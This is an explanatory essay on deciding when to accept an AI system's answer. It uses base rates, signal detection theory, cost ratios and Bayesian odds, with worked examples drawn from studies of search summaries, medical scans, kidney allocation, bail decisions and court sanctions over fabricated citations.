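# How sure should people be before they accept an AI answer?

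## What can go wrong when someone accepts or rejects an AI answer?

People who ask an AI system about medicine, law, software or history usually cannot tell whether the answer is right, so they have to accept or reject it based on whether it looks right. They can go wrong by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. The first mistake gets most of the attention. The second is seldom noticed, because hardly anyone goes back to check an answer they rejected.

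Take a reviewer with a batch of 1,000 AI answers, of which 900 are right. The share of right answers in the batch before anyone examines it, here 0.9, is the *base rate* (π). The reviewer does not know which 100 answers are wrong. She accepts 806 and rejects 194, and an answer key later gives this tally:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 756 (correct acceptance) | 144 (false rejection) | 900 |
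| Answer is wrong | 50 (false acceptance) | 50 (correct rejection) | 100 |

A *false acceptance* is accepting an answer that is wrong, and a *false rejection* is rejecting one that is right. She accepted half of the wrong answers, but only about 6% of the answers she accepted were wrong, because wrong answers were rare. She made mistakes more often when she rejected answers, since almost three quarters of those were right.

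A base rate near 0.9 is realistic for some uses. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) describes a test by the startup Oumi of the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. On 4,326 searches, the summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. Google disputes the test, saying that its benchmark contains errors and does not resemble what people really search for. The second objection matters to anyone who wants to use the 91% figure elsewhere, because a base rate applies to a particular system answering a particular set of questions. When Google tested the newer model on its own, 28% of the output was incorrect. Google says the summaries are more accurate because they draw on search results.

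A person who rejects an answer turns to a *fallback*, which can be their own answer, another source, or no answer at all. The Star reports that Stephen Punwasi, a Toronto data analyst, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and got a summary saying there were no credible reports of his death. A newspaper headline about the death appeared directly below it. With a fallback that close, rejecting an answer takes almost no effort, and even a false rejection would have done little harm. A traveller who rejects a correct translation in a town where nobody shares their language is much worse off.

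The fallback also determines how much a correct rejection helps. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets of two-way judgements made with AI advice, such as whether a skin lesion is malignant or a video is fake. The fallback there is the person's own first judgement, and because there are only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. With an open question, rejecting a wrong answer doesn't reveal the right one. For example, one of the Google summaries gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. A reader who rightly distrusts that date still doesn't know the correct one until they find the newspaper report from May 1986.

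Research on people and AI mostly calls these mistakes *over-reliance*, following AI advice that is wrong, and *under-reliance*, not following AI advice that is right. These terms closely match false acceptance and false rejection, but researchers disagree about which cases to count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. In ten of them, researchers counted every case. In another ten, they counted only the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice, since agreement may be coincidence. Suppose someone wrongly believes that the Marley museum opened in 1987, then reads the same date in a Google summary and accepts it. The broader count treats this as over-reliance, while the narrower count excludes it because the person would have been wrong anyway. Researchers can therefore report different rates of over-reliance for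 identical behaviour.

### How convincing an answer looks

The reviewer in the example accepted 50 wrong answers, but that count doesn't show whether she cannot tell good answers from bad ones or simply accepts most answers. Psychologists' standard tool for separating these two explanations is *signal detection theory*. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) traces the theory's central idea to the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner, who noticed that when people compare two nearly equal weights, the lighter one sometimes feels heavier. Fechner attributed this to random noise in the nervous system. On this account, people who choose the wrong weight are not guessing but honestly reporting a sensation that noise has distorted.

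A reviewer of AI answers goes by how convincing each one looks. Each of the 1,000 answers can be placed on a line from "not at all convincing" on the left to "completely convincing" on the right. The right answers form a bell curve. The wrong answers form another, further to the left, because on average they look a little less convincing. If the two curves did not overlap, reviewing would be easy.

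Right and wrong answers can look alike. The mistaken museum date came with links to three websites, one of which gave both 1986 and 1987. In Oumi's February test, 56% of the correct summaries linked to pages that did not fully support them, so a reader who followed the links would often have found weak support for a true statement. The same problem arises in longer work. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective with no outward sign. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

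No point on the line separates all the right answers from all the wrong ones, so the reviewer has to pick a cut-off and accept whatever looks more convincing than that. H is the share of right answers she accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers she accepts. They are the parts of the right-answer and wrong-answer curves, respectively, that lie beyond the cut-off. In the table, H is 756 out of 900, or 0.84, and F is 50 out of 100, or 0.50.

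From H and F it is possible to work back to the curves. The function z converts a share into a distance on a standard bell curve, in units of the curve's width (standard deviations). A share of one half gives z = 0, 0.84 gives about +1, and 0.16 gives about −1; in a spreadsheet the function is NORM.S.INV. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The first quantity, d′ ("d-prime"), measures *discrimination*, or how well the person tells right answers from wrong ones. It is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. The second, c, is the *criterion*, or how far the cut-off sits from the midpoint between the peaks. A negative c means that the cut-off is to the left of the midpoint and the person accepts readily, while a positive c means that they are strict. For the reviewer, z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.50) is 0, so d′ is 0.99 and c is −0.50. Her curves are about one standard deviation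 apart, so they overlap a great deal, and she leans towards accepting.

The formulas assume two bell curves of equal width, and real data often don't fit that assumption. They also fail when H or F is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Someone who accepts everything, for example, has H and F both equal to 1. Researchers apply a small correction to such scores or, better, collect more answers. They also need wrong answers to compute d′, because a person who accepts 25 right answers out of 25 may be an excellent judge or may be accepting everything without reading it.

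Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using this theory to study people whose job is to catch an AI's errors. Berger and colleagues apply it to ordinary advice, with H and F defined as above except that they count only the cases where the person and the AI disagree. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), who are designing tests of how well people work with AI assistants, instead treat the error as the thing to detect in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. Their "hit" is an error corrected and their "false alarm" is a true statement changed, so their hit rate is 1 − F and their false alarm rate is 1 − H. The same formulas then give the same d′, but c changes sign.

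### Two ways to catch more errors

Suppose two reviewers, Ruth and Omar, both start with the record in the table, and their manager wants them to catch more than 50 of the 100 wrong answers. Ruth studies the subject until wrong answers look wrong to her more often. Omar learns nothing about the subject, but he reads a few alarming stories about AI mistakes and starts rejecting answers more readily. In the next batch, which again has 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, each catches 84 of the wrong ones.

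| | Errors caught (of 100) | Right answers rejected (of 900) | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the start | 50 | 144 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Ruth, better informed | 84 | 144 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Omar, more suspicious | 84 | 450 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.0 | +0.5 |

A manager who looks only at caught errors cannot tell Omar and Ruth apart. But Omar has rejected 306 more right answers than before to catch 34 more wrong ones, or nine for each. Some loss was unavoidable because his curves for right and wrong answers have not moved, so raising his cut-off rejects more of both. Ruth's curves have moved apart, so she could catch more errors without rejecting any more right answers. Peh and colleagues conclude that a test of checking rewards suspicion if only caught errors earn marks. They recommend planting true but surprising statements among the errors and deducting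 marks when people change them.

Ruth's c has also changed, from −0.5 to 0, although she accepts exactly as many right answers as before. This is because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which shifted when the wrong-answer curve did. A change in c is a reliable sign of changed suspicion only when d′ has stayed the same.

With her new skill (a d′ of about 2), Ruth could also have used a more lenient cut-off, accepting 98% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. She would then catch no more errors than at the start, but she would reject only 18 right answers instead of 144. Wixted uses these same two pairs of rates, in a memory test with equal numbers of old and new faces, to show how badly a plain percentage of correct decisions can mislead. In that test the balanced person scores 84% and the lenient person 74%, though their memories are equally good. On a batch with 900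 right answers in 1,000, the balanced reviewer still scores 84%, but the lenient one scores 93%. Someone who accepted the whole batch unread would score 90%, which is higher than Ruth's score in the table.

While the curves overlap, a reviewer who accepts any answers will accept some wrong ones, however well she has placed her cut-off. Accepting one wrong answer is over-reliance in the usual sense, but it is weak evidence that she accepts answers too easily. Peh and colleagues reserve the term for a cut-off that is too lenient for the stakes. Showing that requires counting both false acceptances and false rejections over many decisions.

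### How sure, and how convincing

"I only accept what I'm sure of" can describe two different rules. One is a threshold on probability, such as accepting an answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. The *acceptance threshold* (p*) is the lowest probability at which accepting is the better choice, and it depends on how bad it is to accept a wrong answer and how bad it is to reject a right one. The other rule is a cut-off on evidence, which sets how convincing an answer must seem before it is accepted, and c is the location of that cut-off.

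When the base rate changes, a reviewer's cut-off on evidence has to change too, even if she wants to be just as sure as before. Suppose an answer looks middling, at the point where the two curves cross. That look is equally common among right and wrong answers, so it gives her no reason to move from the base rate. The answer is 90% likely to be right in the batch with 900 right answers in 1,000, but 50% likely to be right in a batch where only half the answers are. If she wants to be 80% sure, she should accept it from the first batch and refuse it from the second. She needs stronger evidence in the second batch to be equally sure, which a colleague could mistake for greater suspicion.

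## How sure should you be, given what each mistake costs?

A reviewer who wants to be 80% sure before she accepts an answer has put a price on her two possible mistakes, whether she knows it or not. Call the cost of a false acceptance C_A and the cost of a false rejection C_R, and let p be the probability that the answer in front of her is right. If she accepts it, she is mistaken with probability 1 − p, so accepting costs her (1 − p)C_A on average. If she rejects it, she is mistaken with probability p, at an average cost of pC_R. Accepting is the better choice when

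(1 − p)C_A < pC_R

Adding pC_A to both sides turns this into C_A < p(C_A + C_R), and dividing by C_A + C_R leaves p alone on the right. The acceptance threshold is therefore

p* = C_A / (C_A + C_R) = r / (1 + r)

where r is the *cost ratio*, C_A divided by C_R. Because only the ratio matters, she can count the costs in dollars, hours or anything else, as long as she uses the same unit for both.

If the two mistakes are equally bad, r is 1 and she should accept anything that is more likely right than wrong. If a false acceptance is nine times as bad as a false rejection, the threshold is 90%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99%. Suppose a false acceptance does nine units of harm and a false rejection does one, and she has 100 answers that each have an 85% chance of being right. Accepting them all lets in about 15 wrong answers, which do 135 units of harm. Rejecting them all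 throws away about 85 right ones, which does 85 units of harm. She does better to reject them all, although most of them are right. With 100 answers at 95%, accepting does 45 units of harm and rejecting does 95, so she should accept.

You can also start with a threshold and use the formula to work out how bad a false acceptance would have to be to justify it. An 80% threshold suits someone who thinks a false acceptance is four times as bad as a false rejection. A 99.9% threshold makes sense only if a false acceptance is 999 times as bad, which is true of few everyday questions.

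All of this assumes that p is *calibrated*, meaning that about 80% of the answers she rates at 80% turn out to be right. If the answers she rates at 90% are right only 75% of the time, she will accept many that she should have rejected at a ratio of 9. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) derives the threshold for medical treatment in the same way and makes the same assumption.

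### What happens after a rejection

Engineers and doctors reached this rule separately, and their versions make the two penalties clearer. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best policy for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify an input. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the policy with a penalty of 0 for a correct classification, 1 for an error and c for a rejection. The system should classify an input only when its probability of being right is above 1 − c, which is 80% if c is 0.2.

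In Chow's rule, every rejection costs c, whether or not the rejected answer was right, so false rejections have no separate cost. The two rules still agree if C_A and C_R measure how much more each mistake costs than the correct choice would have. Accepting a wrong answer costs 1 and rejecting it would have cost c, so C_A is 1 − c. Rejecting a right answer costs c and accepting it would have cost nothing, so C_R is c. The formula then gives p* = 1 − c, and a c of 0.2 corresponds to an r of 4. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds the condition that a rejection must cost more than a correct answer and less than an error. If declining to answer cost more than being wrong, the system should always answer.

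Suppose an AI system tells someone that a shop is open. A wasted trip would take an hour, and phoning the shop to find out would take six minutes. That is a tenth as long as the trip, so the person should accept the AI's answer only if it is at least 90% likely to be right. If phoning would take half an hour, the threshold drops to 50%. People should therefore be surer of an AI answer before accepting it when they have an easy alternative to relying on it.

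Doctors know the rule from the work of Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. In the version given in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor who can do no further tests should treat when the probability of disease is above harm / (harm + benefit). The benefit is how much better off treatment leaves a patient who has the disease, and the harm is how much worse off it leaves a patient who doesn't, both compared with the fallback of no treatment. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) adds the option of testing first, which splits the single threshold into two. The basic idea goes back at least to a 1922 work by Angstrom, the source of the cost model in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025). In that model, the threshold for acting is C/L, where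 C is the cost of acting and L is the loss from failing to act when action was needed.

These differences are easy to get wrong. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, which brought the formula to many machine-learning researchers, warns against measuring different costs from different starting points. In Elkan's example, a bank earns 1 on a loan if the customer repays it, loses 5 if the customer defaults, and earns nothing on any applicant it refuses. C_A is then 5 and C_R is 1, so the bank should lend to anyone who is at least 83% likely to repay. If the bank counted the profit of 1 twice, as a gain on each good loan and as a loss on each good applicant it refuses, C_R would be 2 and the threshold would fall to 71%. The bank would then lend to people it should turn away.

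Elkan also shows that r can change from one case to the next. When a card company approves a legitimate purchase, it earns 2% of the price, and when it approves a fraudulent one, it loses the whole price. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent more fraud. On these figures, the company should approve a $10 purchase if it is at least 60% likely to be legitimate, but a $1,000 purchase only if it is at least 96% likely to be.

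People who reject an AI's answer often fall back on their own. Suppose that a person and the AI disagree, and that a wrong answer would be equally bad from either of them. She should accept the AI's answer whenever p, the chance that it is right, is greater than q, the chance that her own is right. With only two options, as in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, one of the two answers must be right, so the threshold is 50%. With more options, both can be wrong, and the threshold can be much lower. Someone who is 25% sure of her own guess about a bird should take an AI suggestion that has a 40% chance of being right, even though it is probably wrong, because her own guess is even less likely to be right.

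### Why "no tumour" needs more certainty than "tumour"

The same person can need two different thresholds for the same AI doing the same task. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, use the example of a clinic where doctors read scans with the help of AI. They give each outcome an illustrative value, where higher is better:

| | Doctor concludes "cancer" | Doctor concludes "no cancer" |
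|---|---|---|
| Patient has cancer | 2 | −10 |
| Patient has no cancer | −1 | 1 |

Suppose the AI reports "no cancer", and rejecting the report means handling the patient as a cancer case. If the report is wrong, accepting it gives −10 and rejecting it gives 2, so C_A is the difference, 12. If the report is right, accepting it gives 1 and rejecting it gives −1, so C_R is 2. The ratio C_A/C_R is 6, and the doctor should be at least 86% sure the report is right before she accepts it. When the AI reports "cancer", the two values swap and the ratio is one sixth, so she should accept the report if it has at least a 14% chance of being right.

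Both thresholds come from a single policy of handling a patient as a cancer case whenever the chance of cancer is above 14%. The same reasoning applies to someone who asks an AI whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat. It makes sense for them to accept "poisonous" on weak evidence, because they can eat something else, but to accept "edible" only when it is close to certain.

### Putting a number on the ratio

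Few people know their cost ratio, r, but they can find it by asking how many right answers they would reject to avoid accepting one wrong one. If the most they would reject is nine, r is 9. Lehner and Yeo describe this kind of questioning for clinics. An expert might say whether missing one cancer because of the AI would be tolerable if the AI helped to find three others, and if not, whether four would be enough. They also suggest using financial costs where records exist, since malpractice insurers already price some mistakes.

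Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) used a survey instead in *How do you feel?*. They asked 160 people to judge how a fictional social network had handled 40 tweets, half of them hateful. Half of the participants used *magnitude estimation*, a method from psychophysics in which people choose their own numbers but give something they mind twice as much a number twice as large. Unlike an ordinary five-point scale, this gives ratios. On a common scale, recognising a hateful tweet scored 18 and recognising a harmless one 36. Flagging a harmless tweet as hateful scored −17, missing a hateful one −28, and passing the decision to a human moderator −5.

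When Lammerts and colleagues applied these scores to three hate-speech detectors on two datasets, the best policy in five of the six cases was to accept every decision the detector made, because people valued correct decisions so highly. They then set the value of correct decisions to zero, reasoning that users simply expect them. On data similar to what the detectors had learned from, the best confidence threshold rose to around 80%. People's ratings of the mistakes had not changed, so the rise came entirely from changing the baseline, which Elkan had worried about. The scores also imply that people minded missed hate speech more than the other mistake, but the paper's discussion concludes the opposite.

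Sometimes researchers have to pick a ratio for how bad one mistake is compared with another, and defend it. Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) did this for donated kidneys in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys that US surgeons recovered from deceased donors never reached a patient. Coordinators have to offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority, and some kidneys deteriorate before anyone takes them. A coordinator who expects this can go outside the order, but that means passing over people with higher priority.

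Pollack and colleagues trained models to predict the probability that someone would take a given kidney within the first 100 offers. They set the cost of keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal queue at 1, and the cost of needlessly skipping the queue at 0.5. If "accepting" means trusting a prediction that someone will take the kidney through the normal queue, r is 2, and the kidney should stay in the queue only when that prediction is at least two-thirds likely to be right. With these costs, their most accurate model identified 3,300 of the 4,944 hard-to-place kidneys of reasonable quality in the test data. It also needlessly diverted 1,870 of 13,612 easily placed ones. The 0.5 is a judgement about how much fairness matters compared with a wasted organ, and it can't be determined from transplant records. Someone who thought the two mistakes equally bad would use a threshold of 50% and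 divert fewer kidneys.

Their system also shows that the exact value of p often doesn't matter. Two simple models each calculate a 99% confidence interval for p and recommend an action only if the whole interval lies on one side of two-thirds. Together they settled 93.5% of the 21,574 test kidneys. The rest, where neither model could decide or the two disagreed, would go to a human expert, though the study used a more complex model instead. A person with an AI answer can do much the same. If her threshold is two-thirds, she doesn't need to know whether the answer is 80% or 95% likely to be right, and she can save her effort for answers that might fall on either side of the threshold.

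### Whose costs count

In the kidney study, both mistakes harm patients. But the person who accepts or rejects an answer often has something of their own to lose too, which can lead them to require more or less certainty than everyone else would want.

Lehner and Yeo add such a loss to the cancer example. If a doctor misses a cancer that she would have caught without the AI, the clinic can suffer a further loss of 30, because reviewers may accuse her of deferring to a machine and the patient may sue. They assume an 80% chance that a review would uncover what happened, which makes the expected loss 24. For a "no cancer" report that contradicts the doctor's own reading, C_A rises from 12 to 36 and the threshold from 86% to about 95%, even though nothing has changed for the patient. Using the AI raises the average value of the outcomes from 0.18 to 0.40 per case. When the clinic also counts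 the blame, its own total is 0.15, so it would be better off without the AI even though the AI helps its patients.

In their simulations, doctors can avoid nearly all of the blame by ignoring the AI whenever it reports "no cancer" and using only its confident "cancer" reports, but patients then lose some of the benefit. Where the AI and the doctors differ most in the cases they get right, the gain over unaided doctors falls from 0.078 to 0.066 per case. All of these figures are invented for illustration, so they show how blame can distort a threshold, but not how often it does.

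There is experimental evidence that what people stand to lose personally changes which answers they accept. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "clock". For each image, the workers chose a category, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then switch to it. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time. An HR specialist would later score them, and a high score improved their chances of a second job at double the pay. For a third of the workers, chosen at random, the specialist saw only how accurate they were. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to score them only on how accurate they would be in the second job.

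Workers switched on 30.5% of the images when their switching was private and on 26.2% when it was visible. Their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when switching was visible, although their first answers were about as good. Like Omar, they had become more suspicious but no better at choosing which recommendations to refuse. Almog checked this by cancelling a random 14% of the switches in the data from workers with privacy. Those workers' gain from the AI shrank to almost exactly that of the workers whose switching was visible. Workers were already too reluctant to switch, since none of them was more accurate than the AI before seeing its advice.

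Almog's model starts from the rule that a worker should switch from her own answer to the AI's when her confidence in her own is no higher than the AI's accuracy, κ. A worker who expects the evaluator to hold AI use against her subtracts a penalty, λ, and switches only when her confidence is κ − λ or less. If the AI is 85% accurate and the penalty is 10 points, she switches only when her confidence is 75% or less, so a worker who is 80% sure keeps her own answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right.

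The workers had some reason to expect a penalty. Almog later asked returning workers to score one another's records and paid them more if they were matched with an accurate partner, but they still marked people down for using the AI. Three extra switches lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. According to Almog's model, a worker who expected a penalty of that size should keep any answer she is more than 49% sure of.

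This penalty is so wasteful because it falls on people who accept AI answers whether the answers are right or wrong. Court sanctions for fabricated citations fall only on lawyers who accepted wrong answers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a federal judge in Alabama thought that fines were too weak a deterrent, so she removed three lawyers from the case, publicly reprimanded them and referred them to the state bar. A fake precedent wastes the time of the court and the other side, and sanctions make the lawyer bear some of that harm. A lawyer who rejects a genuine citation loses only the few minutes it takes to find the case in a legal database. Accepting a fake citation does far more harm than rejecting a genuine one, so a lawyer has little excuse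 for accepting a citation without checking it.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shifted the cost of a wrong answer from the person who accepted it to the company whose chatbot gave it. The airline's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website. A tribunal in British Columbia saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. When companies have to pay for their chatbots' mistakes, customers risk less by trusting the answers, and the companies have more reason to prevent the mistakes.

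### When the ratio is uncertain

Even without private costs, people disagree about r. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the ratio in medicine as subjective, varying between clinicians and between patients. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this in their formula by multiplying the harm of treatment by the weight a patient gives it, so a patient who minds the harm twice as much has a threshold twice as high.

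A person who cannot say whether r is 5 or 8 may still be confident that it is more than 3 and less than 20. *Decision curve analysis* is a way to make use of such a range. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006 to compare medical tests and prediction models with the simple policies of treating everyone or treating no one. They score each option by its *net benefit*. For somebody reviewing AI answers, this is the share of answers she rightly accepts minus the share she wrongly accepts, with each wrong one counting r times:

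net benefit = πH − (1 − π)F × r

Here π is the base rate, H is the share of right answers that she accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers that she accepts. The analyst calculates the net benefit of each option for every plausible r and sees which is highest. The table shows the results for the 1,000 answers from the earlier example, 900 of them right, with the reviewers' cut-offs held fixed. Each entry is the net benefit multiplied by 1,000.

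| | r = 1 (threshold 50%) | r = 5 (83%) | r = 20 (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 800 | 400 | −1,100 |
| Ruth and Omar at the start | 706 | 506 | −244 |
| Omar, more suspicious | 434 | 370 | 130 |
| Ruth, better informed | 740 | 676 | 436 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving Ruth's improvement aside, the best policy is to accept everything if r is below 2.9, use the original cut-off if r is between 2.9 and 9, use Omar's more suspicious approach if it is between 9 and 28, and reject the whole batch unread if it is above 28. A manager who knows only that r is somewhere between 3 and 8 therefore knows enough to tell Omar to return to the original cut-off. To choose between Omar and the better-informed Ruth, the manager doesn't need to know r, because Ruth does better than Omar at every ratio, even where rejecting everything would be better than using either of them.

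Doctors use the method to choose between prediction models that are good in different ways. *Decision curve analysis* gives the example of two models for estimating a man's risk of prostate cancer before a biopsy. One was better at separating men with cancer from men without it, but the probabilities it gave were somewhat inaccurate. A doctor can choose between the models by comparing their net benefit over a reasonable range of thresholds, but not from those two facts alone.

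Sometimes the best option changes partway through the plausible range of r. Flores and colleagues propose averaging each option's expected loss over that range, leaving out ratios that nobody would defend. They contrast this with the usual practice of reporting the percentage of correct decisions, which amounts to assuming that the two mistakes are equally bad (r = 1), though they seldom are. In their survey of 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, this percentage was the most common measure at two of the three.

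In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) asked how bad a false positive must be, relative to a false negative, for one decision-maker to beat another. They used data from 1,891 arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release someone without payment or demand cash bail. A false positive here is cash bail for someone who would have behaved well if released, and a false negative is release for someone who goes on to miss a court date or commit a crime. A risk score based on age and criminal history also produces a recommendation, which the judge saw in a random half of the cases. Seeing it made no significant difference to how often the judge was mistaken. They then asked whether the judge alone would do better than the score alone.

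The researchers compared the judge alone with the score alone, treating a false positive as anywhere from a hundredth to a hundred times as bad as a false negative. For missed court dates, the judge alone is the better choice when a false positive is at least 1.63 times as bad as a false negative. For new violent crime, the threshold is 0.35 times. Below those thresholds the data don't show that either is better, and they don't show that the score alone is better at any ratio tested. One reason those cases remain unsettled is that nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it, so the researchers could only put limits on the score's error rate.

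A voter who thinks a violent crime is twice as bad as an unnecessary bail order therefore has good reason to prefer the judge. Many people would say the crime is ten times as bad, and for them the study is inconclusive. The results also come from interim data, which Ben-Michael and colleagues present as an illustration of their method.

### Who should set the threshold

If the threshold depends on how bad a mistake would be, then accepting a statement involves a value judgement as well as a factual one. The philosopher Richard Rudner made this argument about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. For example, Rudner said we should want much better evidence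 that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should say how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do about it. His reason was that the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough to give to animals but not to children, so no single verdict on whether it is free of live virus will suit everyone who might use it.

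Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report probabilities without accepting hypotheses. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey answered that being 90% confident of something is different from accepting a further claim about one's confidence. Jeffrey's answer seems right about a person's own beliefs, but it is less convincing for a percentage that a company shows to the public, because someone at the company had to decide that the evidence for its accuracy was good enough.

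If Rudner is right, an AI system that states an answer flatly has applied a threshold, and the reader had no say in the cost ratio behind it. Suppose an answer about a court case is 92% likely to be right. That is high enough for someone playing a quiz, with an r of 1, but far too low for a lawyer with an r of 99. Both would see the same flat answer or the same refusal, and a refusal would protect the lawyer but be useless to the quiz player.

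Under Jeffrey's division of labour, the system would give them both the 92% and each would apply their own threshold. The people who know most about the consequences would then make the choice, but they can choose well only if the 92% is calibrated and they have thought about how bad each mistake would be for them. Many answers come with no percentage, so the reader has to estimate one, starting from how often the system has been right about similar questions.

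## How should the AI's track record change what you accept?

Someone who wants to know how likely an answer is to be right has two things to go on: how often the system is right about questions of this kind, and how convincing this answer looks. Bayes' rule combines them, and it is simplest with odds. An answer with a 90% chance of being right has odds of 9 to 1. The rule is

odds after looking = odds before looking × likelihood ratio

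Before you look at an answer, the odds that it is right are π/(1 − π), where π is the base rate. The *likelihood ratio* is the share of right answers that look like this one, divided by the share of wrong answers that do. Suppose 60% of an AI's right answers come with a precise page reference, and 20% of its wrong answers do. A page reference then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it triples the odds. If they were 9 to 1, they become 27 to 1, which is a probability of about 96%.

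The acceptance threshold, p* = r/(1 + r), is the same thing as odds of r to 1. A reviewer should therefore accept an answer when

likelihood ratio ≥ r(1 − π)/π

Suppose r is 9, so she always needs to be 90% sure. If half the AI's answers are right, she should accept only those with a likelihood ratio of 9 or more. If 90% are right, the required ratio falls to 1, and she can accept any answer that looks at least as much like a right answer as a wrong one. If 99% are right, it falls to 1/11, and she should accept even an answer whose appearance is ten times as common among wrong answers as among right ones.

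*Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a similar example of software that detects AI-written essays. It flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 19. About 16% of flags are right if 1% of the essays are AI-written, and 95% are right if half of them are. A teacher who thinks a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed case should act on the same software's flag in the second situation but not in the first.

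### From a ratio to a cut-off

The two bell curves turn this rule into a place for the cut-off. Let x be an answer's distance to the right of the midpoint between the curves. The peak for right answers is at d′/2 and the peak for wrong answers is at −d′/2, so the heights of the curves at x are proportional to e^(−(x − d′/2)²/2) and e^(−(x + d′/2)²/2). Dividing the first by the second leaves e^(d′x), which is the likelihood ratio. The best cut-off, c, is the point where that equals the required ratio. Taking logarithms gives

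c = ln[r(1 − π)/π] / d′

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) gives this formula for experiments on perception. *Atomoxetine modulates the relationship between perceptual abilities and response bias*, a study of monkeys, credits the part inside the logarithm to Tanner and Swets. Peh and colleagues apply the formula to people who check AI-written text, but they invert the ratio because they treat the error as the signal.

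A higher cost ratio, r, makes the cut-off stricter, and a better track record makes it more lenient. The two effects cancel out when r equals the odds that an unexamined answer is right, for example when r = 9 and π = 0.9.

Because the formula for c divides by d′, a poor judge should move her cut-off further than a good one. At r = 9 and π = 0.99, a reviewer with a d′ of 3 should set c at −0.8, and one with a d′ of 1 should set it at −2.4. Someone who can barely tell right answers from wrong ones should base her decision almost entirely on the AI's track record and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

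### What to do when the AI improves

In this example, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 and an r of 9 has 1,000 answers to review. The table measures losses in units of one false rejection, so each false acceptance counts as 9.

| Answers that are right | Best c | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Cost at best c | Cost at c = 0 | Cost of accepting everything | Cost of rejecting everything |
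|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.2 | 4% | 0.4% | 493 | 1,543 | 4,500 | 500 |
| 90% | 0 | 69% | 31% | 555 | 555 | 900 | 900 |
| 95% | −0.7 | 89% | 60% | 370 | 432 | 450 | 950 |
| 99% | −2.4 | 99.8% | 97% | 89 | 333 | 90 | 990 |

When 90% of the answers are right, her best policy leads her to reject about 278 right answers and accept about 31 wrong ones, for a total penalty of 555. The penalty would be 900 if she accepted everything or rejected everything, so she does better by using her judgement.

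The company behind the AI then releases a better model, which gets 99% of the answers right. If she keeps her old cut-off, she will reject about 305 right answers to catch seven wrong ones, for a total loss of 333. Accepting the whole batch unread would bring a loss of only 90. Her cut-off was right for the old model, but with the new one her checking does more harm than good, even though she is equally careful.

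Moving to the new best cut-off brings her cost down to 89, less than one unit better than accepting everything. That improvement is almost certainly not worth reading all 1,000 answers. As AI systems improve, weak reviewers stop being useful long before strong ones do. A reviewer with a d′ of 3 could still bring the cost down to 32.

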